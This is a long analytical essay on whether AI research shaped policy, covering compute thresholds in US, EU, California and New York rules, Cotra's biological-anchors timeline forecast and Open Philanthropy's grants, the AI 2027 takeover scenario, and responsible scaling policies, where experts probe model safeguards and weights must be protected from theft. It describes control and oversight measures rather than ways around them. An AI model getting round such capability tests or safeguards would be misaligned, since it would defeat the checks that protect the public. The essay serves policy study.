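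The matching number is weaker evidence than it looks. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary promises from AI companies about models more powerful than the best ones then available. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, had probably used a little over 10²⁵ operations. An official who wanted to turn "more powerful than GPT-4" into a round number would quite naturally have gone up to the next power of ten. Suppose that the numbers would match 60% of the time if the paper mattered and 40% of the time if it did not. Starting from a probability of 0.3 that it mattered, the match raises that to only

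(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39.

Commerce also had a precedent. Since the Cold War, its export rules had required licences for computers above certain speeds, and in the 1990s officials had to keep raising the limits because ordinary machines caught up. An official who knew those rules would not have needed a think tank to suggest counting operations. But the rules covered the speed of machines, and a training threshold also depends on the idea that the total number of operations used in training indicates something about the resulting model. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the order, already believed this because of OpenAI's research on scaling laws.

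The order's threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, clearly did not come from the 2023 paper. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models out of their definition and suggested that other rules should cover them. The drafters must have had other advisers or done some of the reasoning themselves. Heim and Koessler later doubted that a compute threshold made sense for biological models, because there is little evidence that scaling laws hold in biology.

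As a rough guess, the order would have had an 85% chance of using a compute threshold even without the 2023 paper. Without any of the research since 2018 that measured training compute and linked it to what models can do, the chance might have been 30%. Officials would still have wanted reports from the leading companies, but they would probably have named the companies or described the models in words.

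### Europe's lower number

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, regulated AI mostly by how people would use it. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Under the final text, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

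No available drafting record shows who chose 10²⁵, but the reason the EU went lower than the US is fairly clear. The Act is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A threshold of 10²⁵ probably caught GPT-4, which was already on the market, and Gemini Ultra, which Google had just announced, while 10²⁶ would have missed both. The EU wanted to regulate the current generation as well as the next, whereas the White House wanted reports on the next. Politicians appear to have decided whom to cover and used a unit from research to set the threshold.

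The negotiators also had access to Biden's order during the last weeks of their talks. If they took the idea from it, counting the two laws as separate successes would exaggerate the research's influence.

### Does compute track risk?

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024 by Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. She concludes that the current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker also co-wrote the 2023 paper that offered 10²⁶ as an example, though that paper states that its 24 authors did not necessarily endorse everything in it.

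She also complains that no model then in use met the criteria of Biden's order. This is less convincing, because the order was meant to catch models that nobody had tested yet. Her point about the changing relationship is much stronger, and later models have supported it. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives

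6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Yet V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. An EU official who looked only at compute would have presumed that Llama posed a systemic risk and passed over V3.

Two other techniques have weakened the link further. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can make a model more capable by using more compute each time it runs. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. Counting run-time compute toward the threshold would be difficult, because the same model could then exceed it for one customer but not for another. Older models benefit only up to a point, though, and Ord thinks GPT-4 could not have made good use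 of 100,000 times more compute at run time.

The other technique is distillation, where a developer trains a smaller "student" model using a large "teacher" model. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, describes how a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher while staying below 10²⁵. It adds that this may not exempt a company from the EU's rules, because the Act also lets officials classify models on other grounds, such as capability tests.

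Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's criticism. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it is only loosely linked to a model's error rate in training, that error rate to the model's abilities, and those abilities to its risk. But they say Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and the safeguards should then depend on how those models do in tests. The EU's law already works somewhat like this, because a provider can argue that its model is safe despite being above the threshold.

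This is a good answer to the worry that a threshold catches harmless models, since a company with a harmless model loses little more than the cost of reporting and testing it. It is much weaker against the worry about dangerous models below the threshold, because the first filter screens those out before the second stage. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* partly answers this second worry by arguing that the models with the most compute have consistently been the most capable. A new danger should therefore appear in them first, which would give regulators some warning before smaller models catch up. The warning may be short, and it helps only if somebody acts on it.

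A regulator who fears particular abilities should lower a compute threshold over time, while one who wants to watch only the leading companies should raise it. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. To keep catching models with the same abilities, the American threshold of October 2023 would need to fall from 10²⁶ to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ by October 2026. But Heim and Koessler report that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. To keep pace with them, the threshold would need to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁷, about 500 times the lower figure.

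If the thresholds stay fixed, they will cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. In mid-2024 only a handful had passed the lower figure, and no company had officially reported passing the higher one. GovAI promoted thresholds and has also helped to document their limits. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says its researchers made this forecast to inform regulation based on compute.

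### The revenue test in California and New York

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that a model cost at least $100 million to train. Both figures appear together in the 2023 paper, which is stronger evidence of copying than the 10²⁶ alone would be. One of the bill's sponsors was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, so researchers had a close connection to the bill. But by then the state could have taken 10²⁶ from Biden's order instead.

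Scott Wiener, the bill's author, defended the number by saying it excluded models that developers had already tested and found unable to cause critical harm. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. The bill would have let companies build such a model if they took precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and gave a reason close to Hooker's, that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

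A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but based the second test on revenue. Any developer of a model above the threshold has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, have the heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework. The revenue test protects startups as training gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026, even without better algorithms.

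SB 53 also departs from the researchers' advice. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first large training run, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total. California and the EU count later training too. The lawmakers' choice has held up better, since developers of reasoning models now use far more compute in those stages.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost, and also covered some models distilled from larger ones. After negotiations with the governor, the state adopted California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds.

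The Carnegie Endowment's proposal would have gone further and regulated large developers as companies, regardless of how much compute any single model used. One advantage is that a company could not escape regulation by distilling its best model into a smaller one. But revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a new lab can build a powerful model before it has many customers. California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds exempts such a lab from the heavier duties.

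### What survived

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Few if any models had passed its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the less than 15 months it was in force, so its direct effect was probably small. The short-lived AI diffusion rule used the same threshold.

The table shows what had come before each text and what remains of it.

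| Text | Threshold | Earlier research and precedents | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | *AI and Compute*; Anderljung and colleagues | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (agreed December 2023) | 10²⁵ | The same two works and the US order | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (introduced February 2024) | 10²⁶ and a cost of $100 million | The same, and the EU agreement | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
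| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶, with revenue of $500 million for the heavier duties | All of the above; Sastry, Heim and colleagues; Heim and Koessler; Hooker | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | 10²⁶ and revenue of $500 million | The same, and SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European threshold now has the strongest enforcement. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It is too early to tell whether these powers have made any model safer.

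The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, contains no compute figure and instead relies on a test of abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners.

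This answers Hooker's main objection, because the tests measure something much closer to the danger. But it loses the advantages that made compute attractive, since a developer cannot calculate its score before training and outsiders cannot check a classified result. That matters little while the scheme is voluntary, but it would be a serious problem for a law with fines. Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, had drawn a similar distinction in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He thought a compute threshold was good enough for getting the leading labs to talk to the government, but probably not for rules that impose real costs.

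Biden's order seems to have mattered most as a precedent, since California and New York kept its threshold after the federal government dropped it. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed it and it covered these two laws, the EU's threshold would be the only one in the table still in operation.

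## The biological anchors forecast and whether it changed any grants

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used training compute to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, three years before governments used it to decide which AI models to regulate. She finished her draft report in July 2020, and her best guess had a median of about 2050. The report became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s and came from the field's largest funder, so it should be the timelines forecast most likely to have changed grants. There is good evidence that it changed what people believed, but very little evidence that it changed which grants were made.

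### How much compute would be enough

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody knew how much compute it would take. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore based six hypotheses on comparisons with nature, which she called anchors. Each hypothesis is an estimate of the compute that might have been enough with the algorithms of 2020.

Three of the hypotheses start from the human brain. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because engineers' designs were probably less efficient than evolution's. A neural network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if it resembled the networks of 2020. Larger networks need more training data, and she estimated how much more by extrapolating from existing networks.

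These three hypotheses differ only in horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. A model that learns to run a company might have to wait for years, and its developers would pay for all the compute it used in the meantime. Training compute is therefore

C = F × H × D,

where F is the compute the model uses per second, H is the horizon length in seconds and D is the number of training examples. In the medium case, H has a median of about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. With about 10¹⁴ examples, which is roughly what Cotra's result implies, the total is

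10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and her estimates for the short and long cases differ by a factor of ten million.

The lifetime hypothesis compares training a model with raising a child. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 10²⁴ in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this total by about 1,000, mainly because AI systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes.

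The genome hypothesis keeps the long horizon but assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains rather than all possible brains, and perhaps engineers could do something similar.

The evolution hypothesis is based on the total computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra took the nematode, a small worm, as the typical ancestor. Multiplying about 10²¹ animals by 10⁴ operations a second per animal and by 10¹⁶ seconds gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

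Cotra then lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP for roughly $1 million. If a little more than that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, which raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Finally, she weighted each hypothesis, mostly by judgement.

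| Hypothesis | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person growing up, at about 1,000 times the cost | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model needs as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
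| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even evolution's total is too little | – | 10% |

The weights add up to 35% before the medium horizon is included and 65% after, so the overall median is close to the medium estimate. That median is about 100 billion times the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3.

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was that its "ecumenical" approach, a weighted mixture of the anchors, treats them as competing hypotheses, only one of which is right. Someone who thinks they are all rough measurements of the same quantity should instead combine them as evidence, which gives a narrower range.

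### From an amount of compute to a date

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of a given amount of computing would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double about every two years. Together these two trends would multiply the physical compute in a training run by about 1.9 a year. Better algorithms would also halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, which makes each operation about 1.3 times as useful every year. Effective compute, which combines physical compute and better algorithms, would then grow each year by a factor of

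1.9 × 1.3 ≈ 2.5.

At that rate, closing a gap of 11 orders of magnitude takes

11 / log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 28 years,

which leads to 2048.

The real model carries the whole range of compute estimates forward, and each trend eventually levels off. Spending, for example, could not exceed about 1% of the largest economy's output. If none of the six hypotheses worked, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. Her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* also includes her conservative settings, which gave 2% by 2036 and a median of 2090, and her aggressive ones, which gave 45% by 2036.

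Hadshar explains in a comparison for the Forecasting Research Institute that these are only the probabilities that a developer could obtain enough compute. Someone would still have to build the model. Cotra labelled the report a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's view, and asked readers not to spread its graphs on social media.

### Where the forecast went wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) and found that most serious estimates by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a median of 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge work. He still thinks most of Cotra's model held up well, because progress came mainly from compute and she came close on spending, which most people badly underestimated. For example, in 2022 a panel of superforecasters, people with strong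 records of prediction, expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050.

Cotra's forecast underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Alexander writes that Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of 11 orders of magnitude takes about 20 years at the first rate and under 11 at the second. But the 3.6 looks like a slip, because Alexander gives the same figure for the observed growth in physical compute alone, and because 20 years from 2020 is 2040, a decade before Cotra's median. His comparison draws on *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), in which John Crox puts the expected rate at about 2.5 and the observed rate at about 12. Crox was checking a later model by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, but Cotra's own trends also imply 2.5.

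The choice between 3.6 and 2.5 affects how we explain the forecast's error. Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, because algorithms improved about threefold a year, not 1.3-fold as she estimated. He says correcting this alone would have brought the forecast very close. But if she expected 2.5-fold growth overall, she also underestimated physical compute by nearly as much. The table applies each correction to the simplified model, starting from 2020.

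| Correction | Physical compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 28 | 2048 |
| Algorithms only | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 15 | 2035 |
| Physical compute only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 16 | 2036 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11 | 2031 |

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't aim at it directly, as they could at a simple image test. Her argument was reasonable, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where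 researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress made the error worse. In the medium-horizon case, she assumed that better algorithms could reduce the compute requirement by at most a factor of about 1,000 over the rest of the century. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years.

Some critics saw early that the model's estimate of algorithmic progress was weak. Cotra herself wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned how much to trust a forecast that rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, predicted faster algorithmic progress and objected that Cotra had used single values for rates that she should have treated as uncertain. This made her range too narrow.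 Her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical estimate.

Another problem went almost unnoticed until 2026. Cotra had judged how far engineers lag behind evolution by comparing human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that these comparisons would have produced much the same result 20 years earlier or later. They were therefore little help in judging the state of AI algorithms in 2020, which she needed to know.

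When Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's model, the average date for full automation of the economy was 2030. This isn't quite a correction of Cotra's forecast, because Davidson's model also lets AI speed up AI research, and Crox added estimates of how much of that research current systems could already do. But the simplified version of Cotra's model gives 2031 without that feedback, so the growth rates probably account for most of the change.

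### The argument over Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method in December 2021, in an essay that called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He thought nobody could use the anchors to estimate how much compute AI would need, because machines would not use compute the way brains do. He also expected researchers to find a new approach well before 2050 that would make the calculation irrelevant. He said that, if pressed on the direction of the error, he would call Cotra's timelines too long.

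The method's earlier record is mixed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. But Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, which now looks better than Cotra's much more careful estimate.

Alexander credits Yudkowsky with being right that timelines would be shorter, but not with giving the right reason. No new approach has replaced deep learning, which paid off sooner than Cotra expected. Yudkowsky had argued that either a fast payoff or a new approach would shorten timelines, and the fast payoff seems to be happening. Yudkowsky considers his essay clearly correct in retrospect. Karnofsky had replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the essay attacked assumptions Cotra's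 report did not make.

It may also be too early to call the forecast wrong. Matthew Barnett, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, points out that Cotra's definition of transformative AI is very demanding. The AI would have to speed up world economic growth tenfold, to between 20% and 30% a year, and Barnett's own median date for that is about 2045. The corrected model doesn't imply that transformative AI should have arrived by now. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is more than the lifetime estimate but only about a hundredth of the short-horizon one.

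Yudkowsky never published a full forecast to compare with Cotra's. In 2017 he made a half-serious bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of reaching kindergarten. One participant in the same discussion took these statements to imply a median forecast of 2028 to 2030. On that reading, Yudkowsky's forecast will prove closer than Cotra's if AI able to replace humanity arrives before about 2037, but not if it arrives later.

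He was probably right that her median was too late and that the anchors could not support a precise date, but he seems to have been wrong that the method was worthless. Correcting two growth rates, both of which researchers could measure, was enough to move the forecast from a date that now looks much too late to a plausible one.

### When a forecast is worth having

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview with Cotra, the host began with the usual case for such work, that people who want to shape a powerful technology need to know when it might appear. That is true only if some plausible answer would change what they do.

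A hypothetical funder can pay either for research that produces results within ten years or for training students, who will take much longer to produce anything. The research is worth 100 units if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and 30 if it arrives later. The training is worth 10 units if transformative AI arrives by 2036. The table gives two possible values for the training if it arrives later, with expected values for a 10% and a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he had a hard time understanding anyone whose estimate fell outside that range.

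| Grant | Worth if AI comes by 2036 | Worth if AI comes later | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 100 | 30 | 37 | 65 |
| Students, if valuable later | 10 | 60 | 55 | 35 |
| Students, if less valuable later | 10 | 35 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

If the students would be worth 60 units later, the funder should train them when the chance is 10% and pay for research when it is 50%. Suppose it thinks a good forecast is equally likely to give either answer. Without the forecast, it has to work with the average, 30%, at which research is better and worth 51 units. With the forecast, it can pick the better grant each time and expect

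(55 + 65) / 2 = 60 units.

The forecast is therefore worth 9 units, minus its cost.

If the students would be worth only 35 units later, perhaps because many other people will be training them by then, research is the better choice whether the chance is 10% or 50%. The choice would change only if the chance fell to about 5%. A forecast within Karnofsky's range would then have no value for this decision, even if it was accurate and greatly changed the funder's beliefs.

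### Beliefs and grants at Open Philanthropy

Cotra's report clearly influenced beliefs. In a survey by Sam Clarke and a colleague, it was the second most common source people deferred to on AI timelines. Karnofsky called its method the biggest input into his timelines that did not depend on trusting other people's judgement.

Even so, his main estimate barely changed. In November 2021 he still put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, as he had in 2016. He now says that his 2021 estimates, including a 50% chance by 2060, also broadly match what he had thought for several years before. The report may have given him better reasons for a view he already held. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. Limits were enough for some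 purposes, since a donor deciding whether to take AI seriously at all doesn't need to choose between 2040 and 2060.

Whether Cotra's report made people expect human-level AI sooner or later depended on what they already believed. Most people thought it was very far off, if they thought about it at all, so 2050 was early for them. Some specialists had expected it sooner. Toby Ord reports that the median estimate among eight people he asked at FHI in 2017 was 2034. The philosopher William MacAskill recalls that people close to Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than the report. If any of them deferred to it, they moved further from what now looks right.

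In December 2025, Yudkowsky invited rebuttals to his complaint that these beliefs decided who got money. He says Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that Cotra's timelines were representative of the organisation, as was a report by their colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He says they also told him to expect views like these to determine his institute's chances of a grant. Such direct testimony about a decision is rare, but it is an applicant's memory of private conversations and doesn't identify a grant that he lost.

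Open Philanthropy had another reason to give Yudkowsky's institute less. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* had heard that academics dismissed the institute's staff as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. The same person cited Open Philanthropy's account of an early grant, made years before Cotra's report. According to that account, Open Philanthropy considered amounts between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest, partly because of the signal a larger grant would send.

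Several people who knew Open Philanthropy accepted Yudkowsky's description of its beliefs but not of its grants. One, who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of its view in 2020, but thought that it made little difference to technical grants. Funders prefer to act as if AI will come soon, because they can do more about an early danger than about one that later generations will also have time to work on. At one point, Open Philanthropy staff refused to tell CHAI what they believed, so that CHAI's researchers wouldn't adapt their own views to please a funder.

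Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, another grantee, made the stronger claim that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than those in the two reports. His main evidence is the 2016 statement in which Karnofsky tied the priority of AI to the chance that it would arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky adds that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

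Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thinks that a funder who supports work on early AI "just in case" attracts researchers who tell it what it wants to hear, and that their papers do more harm than good. He also complains that when Open Philanthropy later ran a contest for criticism of its views on AI, all the prizes went to people who argued for longer timelines or lower risk. If so, awarding the prizes was a real decision about money, but it rewarded people for disagreeing with Cotra, so her report can hardly have caused it.

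If Shlegeris and Karnofsky are right, Open Philanthropy did not base its grants on a mistaken forecast, but Cotra's report also deserves very little credit for those grants. The organisation had made AI a priority four years before she finished it and was already planning for early arrival. Its researchers also published other estimates. One, from 2021, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 8%, less than half of Cotra's figure, and Davidson's 2023 model gave much earlier dates than hers. Nobody in the discussion named a grant that was made or refused because of the report.

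Some grants depended on factors that no forecast would change. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, did not think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy work.

A list of grants from 2018 to 2022, sorted by how soon staff expected each to produce results, would be much better evidence than these recollections. If the report mattered, the mix of short-term and long-term grants should have changed after mid-2020. As a rough guess, there is a 15% chance that more than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's AI money in 2021 and 2022 would have gone elsewhere if Cotra had never written the report.

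### Good decisions with a bad forecast

Karnofsky now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, so he accepts that his old timelines may have been bad, but he denies that this makes his decisions bad. A trader can make a good decision about whether to buy a share, and protect herself against losses, without working out the odds of every future price. A funder can likewise look for grants that do well across many possible arrival dates instead of relying on one.

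Karnofsky also thinks that following the advice of the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some wanted to spend as fast as possible. CSET's first grant, in 2019, was the kind of policy grant they might have cut. He is defending his own record, but he is right that accurate forecasters can give bad advice about grants.

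His argument works less well for the speed of spending. A donor who expects transformative AI in ten years should usually spend much faster than one who expects it in forty. Open Philanthropy seems to have accepted this by 2026, when it gave shorter timelines as one reason for moving faster. If Cotra had used the right growth rates in 2020 and published a median near 2030, there was perhaps a 40% chance that the organisation would have spent substantially more on AI over the next two years. The extra money might not have achieved much at first, because new research groups take time to build and the former CHAI researcher recalls few projects in 2020 that were ready to spend money on warning the public. Still, if the error did harm, it was most likely by slowing spending.

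### Daniel Kokotajlo and AI 2027

The report had a clearer effect on Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who thought it was the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. He compared Cotra's framework to climate scientists' models and argued that everybody should start from it and change whatever they disagreed with. He replaced the values in her spreadsheet that he thought were wrong and got a median of about 2030. Karnofsky now says that Kokotajlo was more correct than he was when they discussed timelines.

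Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can produce a forecast of 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for numbers to support it. Kokotajlo agrees that people often do this, but remembers the model changing his intuitions, not the other way round. He is recalling private thinking from several years ago, so nobody can check this. Either way, the framework showed which numbers he and Cotra disagreed about, and some of them were growth rates that other people could later measure.

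In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. They presented it as a plausible course of events, not a confident prediction. The project describes its later forecasting model as continuing a line of work that runs from Moravec through Cotra and Davidson.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post called "What 2026 looks like", which turned out to be fairly accurate, and he says its success also inspired AI 2027. One participant in Yudkowsky's discussion thinks that Kokotajlo's models obviously don't build on Cotra's and finds it odd that he credits her. Kokotajlo's account deserves more weight, since he gains little by sharing the credit, but he could have written a story about the near future without her spreadsheet. A reasonable guess is that something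 like AI 2027 had a 70% chance of appearing by the end of 2025 even if Cotra had never written her report.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. He said he was unsure whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might carry on. Two months later the administration published its AI plan, whose main aim was to win the race. Vance's interest therefore shows that AI 2027 reached at least one senior official, but it isn't evidence that the scenario changed a decision. A story about two countries racing towards superintelligence can also lead an official to conclude that his own country must go faster, much as Altman did about Google in 2015.

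## Responsible scaling policies and whether adopted commitments bind

Nobody has named a grant that Cotra's forecast changed, but there is public evidence that research influenced responsible scaling policies. The dates on which companies adopted them are public, and Anthropic thanked the researchers who inspired its policy. It is much harder to tell whether the companies then behaved differently. Adopting a policy is a real decision, but it requires little of a company at first, because most of the burden comes later, when a model turns out to be dangerous enough to trigger the policy's restrictions.

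### How the commitments work

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the group was still called ARC Evals, describes the general design. A developer names in advance a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require, then tests its models for that capability. If a model has it and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops releasing the model, or stops training stronger ones, until they are. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check compliance, and wanted any changes to the policy to be slow and public.

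METR's main example is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need to prevent every user, including its own staff, from getting that help, and prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights (its parameters), because a thief could run a copy without any restrictions. If the developer could not prevent misuse by users, it could not use the model even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and develop no more such models until its security improved.

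Anthropic turned this design into a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Its first policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. ASL-1 includes chess programs. ASL-2 includes chatbots whose advice on bioweapons is no more useful than a search engine's, and Anthropic placed its own models at this level in 2023. ASL-3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy.

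Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it helped novices get much further towards a weapon than a search engine did. Anthropic then needed unusually strong security for the weights and had to ask world-class experts to try to get past the model's safeguards. If the experts found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, Anthropic could not release the model. If its safeguards fell too far behind, Anthropic had to pause training of more powerful models.

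A company in that position has three options. It can comply, at a cost C in delay and engineering. It can break the policy, at a cost B in reputation and in the trust of its staff. Or it can rewrite the policy first, at a cost W. If it cares only about these costs, it will comply when

C < B and C < W.

A policy that a company would never dare to break can still fail to bind, because the company can rewrite it. Suppose breaking the policy would cost $500 million and rewriting it would cost $200 million. The company complies if complying would cost $50 million, but rewrites the policy if the next level of safeguards would cost $1 billion. At Anthropic, the board had to approve policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. This made rewriting harder but left the decision inside the company.

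### Who had the idea

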